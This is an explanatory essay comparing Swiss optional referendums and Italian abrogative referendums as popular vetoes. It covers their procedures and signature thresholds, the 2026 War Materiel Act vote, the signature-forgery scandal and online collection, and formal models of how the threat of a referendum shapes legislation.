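# Swiss optional and Italian abrogative referendums as popular vetoes over legislation

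## What can Swiss and Italian citizens strike down?

Swiss and Italian citizens can force a national vote that can strike down a law passed by parliament. The Swiss optional referendum is a vote on an act passed by parliament, held only if 50,000 voters or eight of the 26 cantons (Switzerland's federal states) request it within 100 days. The Italian abrogative referendum is a vote on repealing all or part of a law already in force, and half a million voters or five regional councils can call one.

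The Swiss optional referendum and the Italian abrogative referendum are both vetoes. The people who collect the signatures choose which legislation to challenge, but formally they cannot propose a replacement. Swiss voters have had this power over federal laws since 1874. Italy's 1948 constitution gave it to Italian voters, but they could not use it until parliament passed the necessary law in 1970.

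### How a Swiss act reaches the ballot

The Federal Assembly, Switzerland's two-chamber parliament, passes the country's federal legislation. Article 141 of the *Federal Constitution of the Swiss Confederation* lists the decisions that voters can challenge. They can challenge federal acts, the normal form for a Swiss law, and urgent acts that are to last more than a year. They can also challenge some federal decrees, which settle a single matter and lay down no general rule. Voters can challenge a treaty if it binds the country indefinitely with no way out, takes it into an international organisation, or contains important legal rules or obliges parliament to pass some.

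Swiss voters cannot challenge ordinances, the more detailed rules issued by the Federal Council (Switzerland's seven-member government) and sometimes by parliament. They also cannot challenge "simple" federal decrees, which parliament uses for matters such as the annual budget. The Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet from the Swiss parliament's staff, reports that parliament passed 1,946 measures in the four terms between 2007 and 2023, of which 900 were not subject to any referendum. That figure overstates how much lawmaking is exempt, because 856 of the 900 were decisions on single matters and only 44 laid down general rules.

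The Swiss constitution requires important rules to take the form of a federal act, which voters can challenge in a referendum, but parliament decides what is important. Treaties raise a similar problem. In 2013 the Social Democrats wanted to open a free-trade agreement with China to a referendum. The lower chamber, the National Council, refused, and the attempt ended there, as Bühlmann recounts in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (2024), a collection of yearly reviews from the University of Bern.

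Opponents of an act have 100 days from its publication in the Federal Gazette, the official journal, to submit their signatures to the Federal Chancellery. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* also requires them to submit, by the same deadline, certificates that the signatories have the right to vote. Cantons that want a vote have the same 100 days. Each canton's law determines who may request one on its behalf, and if the law doesn't specify, the cantonal parliament decides.

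If nobody gathers enough support for a referendum, the act takes effect. Otherwise, it has to wait for the vote, in which a "yes" keeps the act and a "no" rejects it. A simple majority of those voting is enough, and the cantons have no separate say. Switzerland has no turnout quorum, so a vote is valid no matter what share of eligible voters takes part. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss national votes, records a turnout of 42.5% for a June 2023 ballot on the Covid-19 Act, and the result stood.

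After a "no" vote, the existing legal situation continues, but parliament may try again. Swiss voters rejected an act on electronic identity in March 2021 and narrowly accepted a new one in September 2025.

### The War Materiel Act, 2025–2026

A recent amendment to loosen the War Materiel Act, which governs Swiss arms exports, went through all of these stages. The National Council backed the changes by 120 votes to 63, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss lawmakers vote to ease weapons exports*, and both chambers held their final votes on 19 December 2025. The same day, terre des hommes schweiz, a charity that opposed the amendment, declared in *Center-right wants arms exports to unjust regimes and terrorist groups* (2025) that a broad alliance would launch a referendum.

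The official text, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), was published on 7 January 2026 with a referendum deadline of 17 April, 100 days later. On 29 April the Chancellery ruled that the request had succeeded, with 58,767 valid signatures out of 58,952 (Bundeskanzlei, *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes*, 2026). Voters accepted the amendment on 29 November with 54.3% in favour. The old export rules had stayed in force for the nearly eleven months between publication and the vote.

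The amendment eases arms exports to 36 partner countries, even when they are involved in armed conflicts (Le News, *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms*, 2026). Supporters argued that the old rules handicapped Swiss manufacturers while the rest of Europe was rearming. Opponents feared for Swiss neutrality and expected more Swiss weapons to end up in war zones.

The act also loosens the requirement that foreign buyers promise not to pass Swiss weapons on. The Federal Council may still demand this promise where foreign policy, neutrality or security calls for it, as Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) correctly reports. Keaten's Associated Press report, *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026), overstates the change by saying the promise would no longer be necessary.

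Another clause, which drew less attention, now allows the Federal Council to depart from the normal export criteria in exceptional circumstances. If it does so for a single case, it must tell parliament's security committees within 24 hours. If it does so by ordinance, the ordinance can run for at most four years, with one extension. Because the optional referendum puts the whole act to a single yes-or-no vote, a voter who liked the rule for partner countries but distrusted this extra power could not accept one and reject the other.

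### Two other kinds of Swiss vote

Swiss voters had three more questions to answer that Sunday, and none of them was an optional referendum.

Swiss voters rejected a proposal to raise value-added tax from 8.1% to 8.5% to help pay for higher pensions, with 55.2% against. The Swiss constitution caps the rates of this tax, so the increase needed a constitutional amendment, and amendments always go to a popular vote. This vote is a mandatory referendum, which takes place without anyone requesting it. Joining a supranational community or a collective security organisation also requires one. Such measures normally need a double majority, meaning most of those voting and most of the cantons.

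The remaining two were popular initiatives, in which 100,000 voters propose a constitutional amendment. Supporters have 18 months to collect the signatures, and the amendment needs the same double majority to pass. An initiative against noisy fireworks passed with 59.8% of the vote and a majority in every canton, and parliament must now write the law to implement it. The other initiative, on the taxation of married couples, failed.

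The initiative is therefore the procedure with which Swiss citizens can add something to the law. An optional referendum only gives them the chance to refuse what parliament has added. Italy has no counterpart to the Swiss initiative at national level. Italian citizens can submit a bill to parliament, but parliament is free to ignore it. (They also vote on some constitutional amendments, under separate rules.)

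### How an Italian law reaches the ballot

Article 75 of the Italian constitution allows a vote to repeal all or part of a law or another measure with the force of law, including the decrees by which the government legislates. The article excludes tax and budget laws, amnesties, pardons, and laws that authorise the ratification of treaties. Swiss voters face no such bar and have decided two matters that an Italian committee could not have brought to the ballot. They approved an economic agreement with Indonesia in March 2021, after opponents had challenged it, and rejected a change to the withholding tax in September 2022.

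Law 352 of 1970 sets out the steps. At least ten citizens register their proposed question with the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. They then have three months to collect 500,000 signatures, unless five regional councils make the request instead. An office of the Court of Cassation checks that the request meets the legal requirements. The Constitutional Court then decides whether the question may go to voters, a review that Swiss opponents of an act do not face. If the court allows the question, the President of the Republic calls the vote for a Sunday between 15 April and 15 June.

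The Italian ballot asks whether voters want to repeal the law, so "yes" is a vote against the law, whereas in Switzerland it is a vote for it. Under Article 75, repeal requires a majority of the valid votes and a turnout of more than half of all eligible voters, so low turnout can save a law that most of those voting want to repeal. When repeal succeeds, the President declares the law void by decree and can delay the effect by up to 60 days. When a majority votes "no", the same law cannot be put to a referendum again for five years.

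Italy's first abrogative referendum was on divorce. Parliament had legalised divorce in December 1970, months after it passed Law 352, and Catholic campaigners collected well over a million signatures for repeal. Italians voted on 12 and 13 May 1974, and about 59% voted against repeal, so divorce stayed legal.

### New acts and old laws

When Italians voted on divorce in 1974, they had lived with it for more than three years. Swiss voters in November 2026 had to judge the new export rules from the text and the campaign, without having lived under them. Italian voters can also challenge much older laws, because their veto has no deadline. In 1981 they voted on life imprisonment, which had been in the penal code since 1930. A Swiss act can be challenged for only 100 days. After that, this procedure can be used only against later amendments to the act.

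| | Swiss optional referendum | Italian abrogative referendum | Swiss mandatory referendum | Swiss popular initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the vote | An act parliament has just passed | All or part of a law in force | Constitutional amendments and a few other measures | A constitutional amendment that citizens propose |
| Who can call it | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | 500,000 voters or five regional councils | Nobody needs to | 100,000 voters |
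| Time for signatures | 100 days from publication | Three months, starting whenever the promoters register | None | 18 months |
| Needed for a "yes" | Majority of votes | Majority of votes, and turnout above half the electorate | Normally a majority of votes and of cantons | Majority of votes and of cantons |
| Effect of a "yes" | The act takes effect | The law, or part of it, goes | The measure passes | The amendment passes |

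Whether the vote comes before or after a law takes effect may well affect the result. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes a 2005 study by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. In the commission's view, the Swiss procedure favours opponents because it keeps the act from taking effect before the vote, and voters are "always more willing to oppose" a law they have not yet seen in operation.

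The Swiss figures suggest that voters are more likely to reject an act before it takes effect than once it is in force, though they don't show that this is always so. Between 2007 and 2023, voters rejected 18 of the 48 acts put to them before taking effect, but upheld all four urgent acts that were already in force. Four cases are very few, and three of them were versions of the Covid-19 Act, voted on during or just after the pandemic, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

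### How often voters use the veto

Most Swiss acts never face an organised challenge. Of the 936 measures open to an optional referendum in the four terms from 2007 to 2023, 52 (5.6%) came to a vote, close to the long-run figure of about 6% in Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy*. The share rose from 2.9% in the first of these terms to 8.6% in the last. It varies more between single years. By Bühlmann's count, opponents forced votes on two of the 63 acts from 2016 and eight of the 68 from 2021.

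Swiss voters upheld the act in 58% of the 209 optional referendums held up to March 2024, according to *Politics* (2024) by the Federal Statistical Office (FSO). They accepted 75% of the proposals in mandatory referendums and only 11% of popular initiatives.

Voters rejected parliament's acts more often in the early years. In the first two optional referendums, on 23 May 1875, a marriage act passed with 51% of the vote and an act on voting rights failed with 49.4%. Voters rejected both acts put to them in 1876.

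At least ten more challenged acts have gone to a vote since March 2024. Voters rejected four, all between September and November 2024: a pension reform, a motorway expansion and two changes to tenancy law. The six they upheld include individual taxation for married couples in March 2026, the War Materiel Act, and a civilian service act covered in gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026). These results leave the long-run share of challenged acts that voters uphold about the same.

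Swiss voters rejected 18 of the 936 acts they could have challenged between 2007 and 2023, or about 2%. That figure leaves out any bill that parliament softened or dropped because it expected to lose a vote.

Italians have voted on several dozen abrogative questions since 1974, often several on the same day. An Italian law survives if a majority votes to keep it, as with the divorce law, or if turnout is too low for the vote to count. The share of Italian laws upheld therefore can't be compared directly with the Swiss share.

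## Who can force a vote, and what does it cost?

Lawmakers need to worry about a veto only if someone can trigger it. In Switzerland, any person or organisation may collect signatures, according to the Federal Chancellery's guide *Kontrolle von Unterschriften für eidgenössische Volksinitiativen*. In practice, groups that already have members, staff and money do most of the collecting.

Trade unions challenged the 2024 pension reform, and the tenants' association challenged that year's two changes to tenancy law. Business federations also collect signatures. The Swiss trade association forced a vote on a new broadcasting fee in 2015 and narrowly lost. Political parties often join such campaigns or start their own. Cantons seldom use their separate right to call a vote. Eleven did so in 2003 against a tax package, which voters then rejected. Another group of cantons challenged individual taxation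 in 2025 without success.

Occasionally, a few citizens force a vote without a large organisation behind them. In 2018, one such Swiss committee forced a vote on a law that let insurers send detectives to watch people claiming benefits, and voters kept the law.

### What 50,000 signatures take

To force a vote on an act, a Swiss committee has to gather an average of 500 valid signatures a day for 100 days. A popular initiative needs only about 182 a day, and its supporters, unlike the opponents of an act, can choose when to start.

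Volunteers collect many of the signatures. Committees that can't find enough volunteers may hire commercial collectors, who charge several francs per signature. At five francs each, 60,000 signatures (enough to allow for some invalid ones) would cost 300,000 francs, excluding campaign spending.

In a chapter of Schaub and Bühlmann's *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz* (2022), Hans-Peter Schaub and Karin Frick found that committees submitted their signatures less than four days before the deadline in 68 of the 73 referendums with known dates. Since 1977, 74% of successful requests have exceeded the minimum number of signatures by more than a fifth. The opponents of the War Materiel Act exceeded it by slightly less than that. The smallest margin was in 1992, when opponents of new rail tunnels through the Alps qualified with 50,051 signatures.

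Nobody knows how often attempts to force a Swiss optional referendum fail. A committee doesn't have to register before it starts collecting signatures against an act, so a failed attempt leaves no official record. Initiative committees do have to register, and about one in three initiatives since 1978 has failed to collect enough signatures. The rate for referendums could be higher, because the deadline is shorter, or lower, if only well-organised groups try.

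The number of signatures is also a poor indicator of how unpopular an act is. Schaub and Frick compared signature totals with vote results going back to the 1890s. Initiatives with more signatures won a larger share of the vote, but for optional referendums they found no reliable link after controlling for other factors, such as support for the act in parliament. They suggest that a 100-day collection mainly tests how well the opponents are organised. A good organisation can collect signatures for almost anything. In Lucerne in the 1980s, pranksters qualified a local initiative to restore a monument to the conductor Herbert von Karajan that had never existed.

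### A threshold that shrinks every year

From 1874, opponents of a Swiss act needed 30,000 signatures within 90 days to force a vote. There were then about 650,000 eligible voters, all of them men, so the threshold was a little under 5% of the electorate. The requirement was still 30,000 in 1971, but by then that was less than 2% of the electorate. When women gained the federal vote that year, the electorate doubled and the threshold fell to about 0.8%.

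In September 1977 Swiss voters approved an increase to 50,000 signatures, about 1.3% of the electorate at the time. Opponents asked on their posters whether referendums were now only for the powerful. In 1996 committees were given ten more days to collect signatures, to compensate for a new duty to obtain the certificates of voting rights themselves before the deadline.

Switzerland now has more than five and a half million eligible voters, and 50,000 signatures are about 0.9% of them. That share is almost as low as the one that led parliament to raise the threshold. Parliament has rejected every further increase proposed since 1977.

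### Do lower thresholds lead to more votes?

Swiss cantons offer a way to test the effect of signature requirements, because each canton sets its own for cantonal votes. *Political Activism When Voters Have a Limited Attention Span* (Barankay 2020) uses data from 21 cantons between 1973 and 1996. It measures each requirement as a share of the canton's electorate and compares each canton with itself over time, so that lasting differences in political culture don't distort the result. Some of the changes were large. In 1994, for example, Valais halved its requirement for constitutional initiatives from about 7% of voters to 3.5%.

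Barankay concluded that signature requirements had no consistent relationship with the number of ballots, and offered two explanations.

The first explanation is that voters have limited attention. Suppose a group needs 10,000 signatures and one person in five is willing to sign. Working alone, it has to approach 50,000 people. If a lower threshold leads a second group to start collecting, people approached by both will listen to only one of them, and the first group may have to approach up to 100,000. Some groups then fail or give up, which cancels out the effect of the lower threshold. The second explanation is that where a vote is easy to force, lawmakers pass laws that give opponents less reason to force one.

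Both explanations were developed for initiatives, and the first fits optional referendums less well. Two committees fighting the same act do not compete in this way, because their signatures count towards the same total. The evidence is also weaker for referendums. In one of Barankay's calculations, a higher requirement went with fewer referendums on cantonal laws, but the link disappeared in a second calculation that allowed for how many votes a canton had held in previous years. "No relationship" is a fair summary of the mixed results, but they are not strong evidence that a national threshold of, say, 200,000 signatures would make no difference.

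Barankay also found that turnout was higher where groups had to collect more signatures, apparently because more people heard about the issue while the collectors were out. (The paper's abstract has this result backwards.) Schaub and Frick found that turnout in national votes was about 3.6 percentage points higher for a proposal with 200,000 signatures than for one with 100,000.

### Do parties gain more than citizens?

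Of the 365 cantonal initiatives in Barankay's data that reached the ballot, only 106 passed. Groups may launch them partly because a vote brings publicity even when they lose.

*When the Dog Walks the Owner?* (Leemann 2011) argues that Swiss parties can use the optional referendum to influence citizens, although it is usually seen as a way for citizens to control parliament. Any party can force a vote, which then fills the news for weeks with a subject the party chose. This is particularly valuable in Switzerland, where parties can't advertise on television or radio. Because collecting 50,000 signatures and running a campaign takes money and effort, it is also a convincing way for a party to show supporters that it will fight for them.

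A party should find a referendum most attractive as a campaign tool when its own supporters agree about an act, rival parties' supporters are divided, and people care about the subject and can easily understand it. The subject might be welfare for the left, and immigration or relations with the European Union for the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the main party of the nationalist right. If parties do use referendums this way, the citizens who sign and vote are partly an audience for a party's election campaign.

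Leemann then tested the argument on 426 bills and proposals from 1995 to 2005, of which 33 went to a popular vote. A vote was more likely when the SVP or the Greens were united against a bill, and when the bill concerned immigration. However, the Greens or groups supporting immigrants, rather than the SVP, had forced the immigration votes, to stop stricter laws. Votes were also no more common as elections approached, when publicity should be worth most. Both findings count against the idea that parties force votes for publicity.

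This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which parties force votes mainly to win elections. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, because with only 33 votes a modest increase before elections would be hard to detect, and a party that truly opposes an act can still benefit from the publicity. Starting a referendum also still takes organisation, which parties are better placed to provide than most citizens.

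### The forged signatures

Paid signature collection became a scandal in September 2024. blue News' *Suspicion of "signature fraud" in many initiatives* (2024) reported that federal prosecutors were investigating commercial firms suspected of forging signatures. The committee behind an initiative for a compulsory citizens' service had filed a criminal complaint after noticing how many of its signatures were invalid. The Federal Chancellery had known of suspected forgeries for some time and had filed its first complaint in 2022. Federal Chancellor Viktor Rossi admitted that the Chancellery should have told the public earlier, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Chancellery intensifies signature verification of initiatives* (2024).

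Rossi also said there was no evidence that any initiative had reached a vote illegally. The known scale of the problem has grown since then. The Chancellery's second complaint, later that month, covered 950 signatures (blue News, *Criminal complaint for allegedly forged signatures*, 2024). Its third covered about 21,000 across five initiatives, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint for false signatures*. Most publicity has been about initiatives, but the Bundeskanzlei's *Monitoring von laufenden Unterschriftensammlungen für eidgenössische Volksbegehren* also mentions suspected cases in optional referendums.

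Municipalities check whether each signatory has the right to vote. They now also report suspicious patterns to the Chancellery, such as the same handwriting on several lines or repeated mistakes in dates of birth. The Chancellery has tightened its own checks too. Since November 2025, officials have had less freedom to accept a signature when someone else has written the signatory's name, because such entries are easier to forge and the forgeries are harder to detect.

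Rossi has since said that the number of suspected forgeries has peaked and is now falling (Swissinfo, *Measures against Swiss ‘signatures scam’ appear to have an effect*). In September 2026 the Council of States, parliament's upper chamber, refused to ban paid collection (Kleinschmidt, *Sammeln von Unterschriften gegen Geld bleibt zulässig*, 2026).

The stricter checks led officials to reject about 10,000 signatures in one year that they would previously have accepted, according to a foundation that promotes direct democracy, cited in *Bundesrat meldet Erfolg gegen «Unterschriften-Bschiss»* (Bernet, 2026). Some people with disabilities can't easily write their name in the form's narrow boxes, and their signatures may now be rejected if someone helps them. Ten thousand signatures spread across all collections won't block many referendums, but losing them could have blocked the one that qualified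 in 1992 with 51 to spare.

### Signing online

The scandal also changed the Swiss debate about collecting signatures electronically. Critics had long seen online signing as a threat to the process, but after 2024 it began to look like a remedy for forgery.

Swiss campaigns already recruit supporters online, but those supporters still have to print, sign and post a form. Only 10–30% of signatures begun online reach the committee, according to figures from the campaign platform WeCollect that Parldigi (2025), a parliamentary group on digital policy, presented at a hearing. At those rates, a committee collecting only online would need about 170,000 to 500,000 people to start the process to get 50,000 signatures.

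In June 2026 both chambers of the Swiss parliament agreed on rules for trials of fully electronic signature collection, as Netzwoche's *Gesetzliche Grundlage für E-Collecting ist bereit für die Schlussabstimmung* (2024, updated 2026) reports. The trials will be limited in time and possibly to certain places. The Federal Council planned to decide at the end of 2026 when they should begin. One proposal would have abolished paper collection, but the National Council changed it so that electronic signatures would exist alongside handwritten ones.

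Italy is well ahead of Switzerland in collecting signatures online. Italian voters have been able to sign referendum requests with a digital identity since 2021, and the state opened its own free platform in 2024. Online signing matters more in Italy than it would in Switzerland because an authorised official, such as a notary or court clerk, has to authenticate each Italian paper signature. The half a million signatures required are only about 1% of the Italian electorate, so the difficulty was largely in organising the officials and street tables.

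Online signing has made it much easier to request an Italian referendum, but repeal still requires more than 25 million people to vote. A proposal to shorten the wait for citizenship reached the ballot in June 2025, but only about 30% of eligible voters took part, so the result did not count.

Cheaper online collection might even make Italy's turnout rule harder to meet. If collectors in the street raise turnout by telling people about an issue, as the Swiss evidence suggests, a campaign that gathers its signatures online loses some of that benefit. It may also lack the network of local volunteers it would have needed to collect signatures on paper. This would matter less to a Swiss committee, which needs only a majority of those who vote. If the Swiss trials succeed and electronic collection becomes permanent, small groups will find it easier to force votes they have a real chance of winning.

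## How can a referendum that is never held change a law?

A group that can force a vote can sometimes influence a bill without collecting signatures. Lawmakers who expect opponents to force a vote and win it may change the bill first or drop it. The prospect of losing such a vote is called the referendum threat, and a change lawmakers make because of it is called an anticipatory effect.

In 1970 the Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the optional referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into negotiation. Politicians who wanted to avoid a vote had to negotiate with anyone who could force one, so they brought interest groups and outside experts into lawmaking. Neidhart called the result a "negotiating democracy", according to Nicole-Berva (2016) in *Swiss direct democracy: a brief history and current debates*.

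Members of parliament can trade concessions with one another, but on voting day people can only answer yes or no, and the authorities have nothing to offer them in return for their support, as Papadopoulos (1995) pointed out in *Democrazia e referendum*. Lawmakers therefore have to make their deals beforehand, with the groups that might call the vote. Kübler (2024) writes in *Citizen participation through direct legislation* that the Swiss government often "sands down the edges" of a proposal when such groups strongly oppose it.

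A group has what Papadopoulos called a "preventive veto" if the authorities believe it could launch a referendum and win. The group may only need to announce that it intends to try. His example comes from Ellen Immergut's 1992 comparison of health policy in Switzerland, France and Sweden. Swiss attempts to give the state a larger role in health care kept failing, even though the right-wing parties in government supported them. Immergut attributed the failures to the referendum rather than to the influence of doctors' associations or the weakness of trade unions.

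A concession can be useful even if it doesn't prevent a referendum. When parliament debated a new energy law, the left and centre parties agreed to spend more on energy-efficient renovation, which partly met the demands of business. The SVP forced a vote anyway, but most of the centre-right Radicals now backed the law, and voters approved it comfortably in May 2017 (Leuzinger, *Threat of referendum 'sword' keeps politicians in check*).

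Nicole-Berva concludes that practice does not confirm Neidhart's thesis, because the risk of a referendum remains unpredictable even after careful negotiation. This is a good objection to the claim that negotiation reliably prevents referendums, but a weaker one to the claim that lawmakers change bills because they fear a referendum, since they can do that and still misjudge the risk.

### How far can the threat move a law?

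Moser (1996), in *Why is Swiss Politics so Stable?*, used a simple model to work out how much the threat of a referendum can change a law. For example, a law might set the strictness of a pollution limit anywhere from 0 to 100. Everyone has a favourite value and likes other values less the farther they are from it. The status quo, which stays in force if the new law fails, is 20. Parliament prefers 80, and the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, prefers 40.

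If parliament passes a limit of 80, a majority votes "no", because 80 is 40 points from the median voter's favourite value of 40, while the existing limit of 20 is only 20 points away. Voters will accept a stricter limit only if it is no farther from 40 than the existing one, so they will accept anything up to 60. A parliament that knows this passes 60. Opponents don't call a referendum because they can't win it, but the threat of one has still lowered the new limit from 80 to 60.

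The median voter likes the new limit of 60 no better than the old limit of 20, because both are equally far from 40. The threat of a referendum has prevented a law that this voter would have liked less than the status quo, but it hasn't produced the law the voter wanted. Parliament writes the bill, so it can choose the acceptable version that suits it best.

The status quo makes a large difference, as the table shows for the same median voter and the same parliament.

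| Status quo | Strictest limit voters accept | What parliament does | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Passes 80 | None |
| 10 | 70 | Passes 70 | Lowers the limit by 10 |
| 20 | 60 | Passes 60 | Lowers the limit by 20 |
| 30 | 50 | Passes 50 | Lowers the limit by 30 |
| Between 40 and 80 | The existing one | Passes nothing | Blocks any increase |

Voters have less bargaining power when they dislike the status quo, because a "no" vote then leaves them with something worse. Moser noted that a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, can therefore weaken the threat of a referendum. If the existing limit of 20 is about to expire and no limit would replace it, voters have to compare parliament's bill with 0 instead of 20, and parliament can pass 80.

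The last row of the table helps explain why Swiss policy can stay the same for years and then change suddenly. If the status quo is 45, voters want a lower limit and parliament wants a higher one, so the limit stays where it is. If the median voter's favourite value later rises from 40 to 60, voters will accept anything up to 75. Parliament can then raise the limit by 30 points at once.

Parliament also has two chambers, which may already hold each other back. Suppose the National Council wants a limit of 80, the Council of States wants 50, and they settle on the midpoint of the range both could accept. Without the threat of a referendum, they would settle on 65. With it, they can't go above 60, so they settle on 55. The threat now lowers the limit by only 10 points, because the Council of States has already brought it down from 80 to 65.

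### Laws that cannot be softened

Some laws leave no room for compromise. In 1977 the Federal Council proposed daylight saving time. Farmers objected that their cows would give less milk, and they forced a vote and won. Linder and Mueller (2021) point out in *Consensus Democracy* that moving the clocks by half an hour would have satisfied nobody.

*The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2016) models choices like this, in which a law either exists or doesn't. The government first decides whether to introduce the law, and voters then decide whether to challenge it. Voters' support for the law, *x*, runs from 0 to 1, and a majority opposes the law if *x* is below 0.5. A challenge always succeeds, but it costs voters *c*, which covers the signatures and the campaign.

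Voters compare what they would lose in each case:

- If they let the law stand, they lose 1 − *x*. This loss is large when they have little support for the law.
- If they block it, they lose *x* + *c*, which is whatever they liked about the law plus the cost of fighting it.

They challenge the law when blocking it costs them no more than letting it stand, so when *x* + *c* ≤ 1 − *x*. This simplifies to:

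*x* ≤ (1 − *c*)/2

If a challenge cost nothing, the threshold would be 0.5, and voters would challenge every law that most of them opposed. The threshold falls to (1 − 0.35)/2 = 0.325 with *c* = 0.35, and to 0.25 with *c* = 0.5. Voters would challenge a law with support of 0.3 at the lower cost but not at the higher one. They would not challenge a law with support of 0.4 at either cost, even though a majority opposes it.

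The government does not know *x* exactly. Its signal of public opinion is right on average but can be too high or too low in any one case. Leemann and Wasserfallen simulated a government that strongly favoured a law, with *c* at 0.5. The outcome always matched what the majority wanted when about 20% of voters supported the law, but never when 40% did. With a more accurate signal, this change took place between 23% and 28% support.

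In this model the veto protects large majorities much better than narrow ones. Leemann and Wasserfallen therefore expected direct democracy to improve policy congruence (agreement between the policy in force and what most voters want) most where voters and politicians disagree strongly. Their surveys in the Swiss cantons supported this.

A narrowly unpopular law is probably less safe than the model implies. The model represents the voters as a single player who weighs the burden of a challenge against the electorate's overall support for the law. But a small group that cares intensely can take on that burden and then win with the votes of people who would never have collected a signature. Opponents defeated a narrowly unpopular Swiss law as early as 1875.

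Leemann and Wasserfallen acknowledge that their model also differs from real life in that governments lose every vote that voters force. In practice, Swiss voters have upheld more than half of the acts challenged. Opponents may force votes they lose because they misjudge public opinion or want the publicity.

### When do lawmakers take the threat seriously?

The threat of a referendum changes a law only if lawmakers believe that someone can force a vote and might win it. If *c* rises to 1 in Leemann and Wasserfallen's formula, the threshold falls to zero and even a very unpopular law is safe. Lawmakers can also underestimate their opponents. Linder and Mueller recall that in 1969, students at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology forced a vote on a new law about their university and won.

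Papadopoulos thought that Italian groups were much less able than Swiss groups to threaten a referendum. Italian parties could pressure campaigners by threatening to dissolve parliament early, and the Constitutional Court rejected 16 of the 50 referendum requests between 1970 and 1993.

Lawmakers also need to have something to lose. *One size fits all?*, a comparison of how Switzerland and Austria involve citizens in assessing technology, describes how voters can make Swiss politicians lose power and reputation. A defeat also wastes lawmakers' work, as when voters rejected a pension reform in 2017 after seven years of effort in parliament.

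Leemann and Wasserfallen's model shows why the cost of defeat matters. Write *g* for the government's own support for a law, *p* for the chance that voters will block it, and *d* for what a defeat would cost the government. If popular initiatives play no part, their condition for introducing the law amounts to:

(1 − *p*)(2*g* − 1) ≥ *p* × *d*

The left side is the government's gain if the law survives, multiplied by the chance of survival. The right side is the cost of defeat, multiplied by the chance of defeat. A government with *g* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2 will go ahead if it thinks the chance of defeat is two-thirds or less. But if defeat costs nothing, the right side is always zero, so the government introduces any law it favours, even if voters will almost certainly block it. The veto can still stop the law, but the government has no reason to consider voters' views beforehand.

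Fear of losing a referendum gives lawmakers little guidance unless they know what voters or organised groups object to. Swiss members of parliament usually have a good idea of these objections, partly because officials have already consulted the groups concerned. According to Linder and Mueller, members can see which articles of a bill caused disputes and where each main group stands.

Finally, lawmakers need time to amend the bill. Opponents collect signatures only after parliament has passed the final text, so a concession proposed during the campaign comes too late. A long drafting process gives opponents time to threaten a referendum and lawmakers time to respond, but in an emergency there may not be time for either.

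### Caution and mistakes

Lawmakers who are unsure what voters want may water down a bill more than necessary or pass one that voters reject. Moser extended his model to show how both can happen.

Suppose the status quo is 0 and parliament wants 50. Parliament knows only that the median voter's favourite value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An interest group knows that value and wants to keep the status quo. The group calls a referendum only if it will win and the law would hurt it more than the campaign would cost.

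If a campaign costs the group the equivalent of 10 points, parliament would have to cut its proposal to 10 to be sure of avoiding a vote. It does better by proposing 50 and risking one. Voters reject that proposal if the median voter's favourite value is below 25, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average result is 37.5.

If a campaign costs the group 40 points, parliament only has to come down from 50 to 40 to make a challenge not worthwhile. It does so, and the law always passes. A group that can campaign cheaply gets no such concession and has to campaign, but it still does better, because its average outcome of 37.5 is closer to the status quo than 40.

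Opponents may also dislike a bill for opposite reasons, a cause of mistakes that Moser's model leaves out. The 2017 pension reform had passed parliament by a single vote. The SVP and the Radicals objected to an increase of 70 francs in monthly pensions, while the far left objected to raising women's retirement age from 64 to 65. Longchamp (1993) had already described how several minorities, each with its own reason to vote "no", can add up to a majority. A revised bill may fail too if parliament gives in to only one of them.

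In the pollution example, lawmakers who feared defeat knew to lower the limit. With the pension reform, they had no such obvious change to make. Removing the pension increase might have satisfied the right, but it would have given the left another reason to vote "no".

Even a bill with broad support can be challenged after parliament passes it. Linder and Mueller explain that when the agreement behind a bill is fragile, a small group may start a referendum, and larger parties may then abandon the compromise and join in. Such cases are hard to predict, which is one reason referendums still surprise experienced politicians.

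### What does it mean if few laws face a vote?

Opponents force a vote on only about 6% of the Swiss acts they could challenge. Linder and Mueller take this as a sign that parliament has a "good flair" for avoiding referendums. They may be right, but the low percentage isn't enough evidence on its own.

A parliament may avoid a referendum by lowering its pollution limit from 80 to 60 to satisfy voters. It may also avoid one because it wanted 60 all along, or because it passes 80 and its opponents can't afford a campaign. The threat of a referendum changed the law only in the first case, but all three would look the same in a list of unchallenged laws. Many unchallenged Swiss acts may also have been too technical or too popular for anyone to want a vote.

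A fall in the number of referendums can even mean that voters have lost influence. In another of Moser's examples, parliament wants a law far stricter than any the median voter could favour. If a campaign costs opponents less than 50 points, parliament proposes 100 and loses half the time, for an average result of 50. If a higher signature requirement raises the cost to 60, parliament proposes 60 and always succeeds. The average result moves from 50 to 60, farther from the status quo and closer to what parliament wanted, even though the disappearance of referendums and parliament's more modest proposals could easily look like successful anticipation.

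The results of the votes that do take place are also hard to interpret. Kübler reports that the government won 30% of optional referendums before 1901, 44% between 1901 and 1960, and 68% between 1961 and 2020. This rise could reflect lawmakers learning to anticipate voters' objections, voters coming to trust the government more, or groups bringing challenges they were less likely to win. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence of what lawmakers would have passed if nobody could have forced a vote.

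## Why did Swiss governing parties share power with their opponents?

Governing parties can avoid losing a referendum by changing the bill or by giving seats in government to the opponents who might call one. From 1848 to 1891 the Radical movement held all seven seats on the Federal Council. Since 1959 the main parties have divided the seats among themselves. The Swiss call this habit of sharing office and negotiating compromises concordance.

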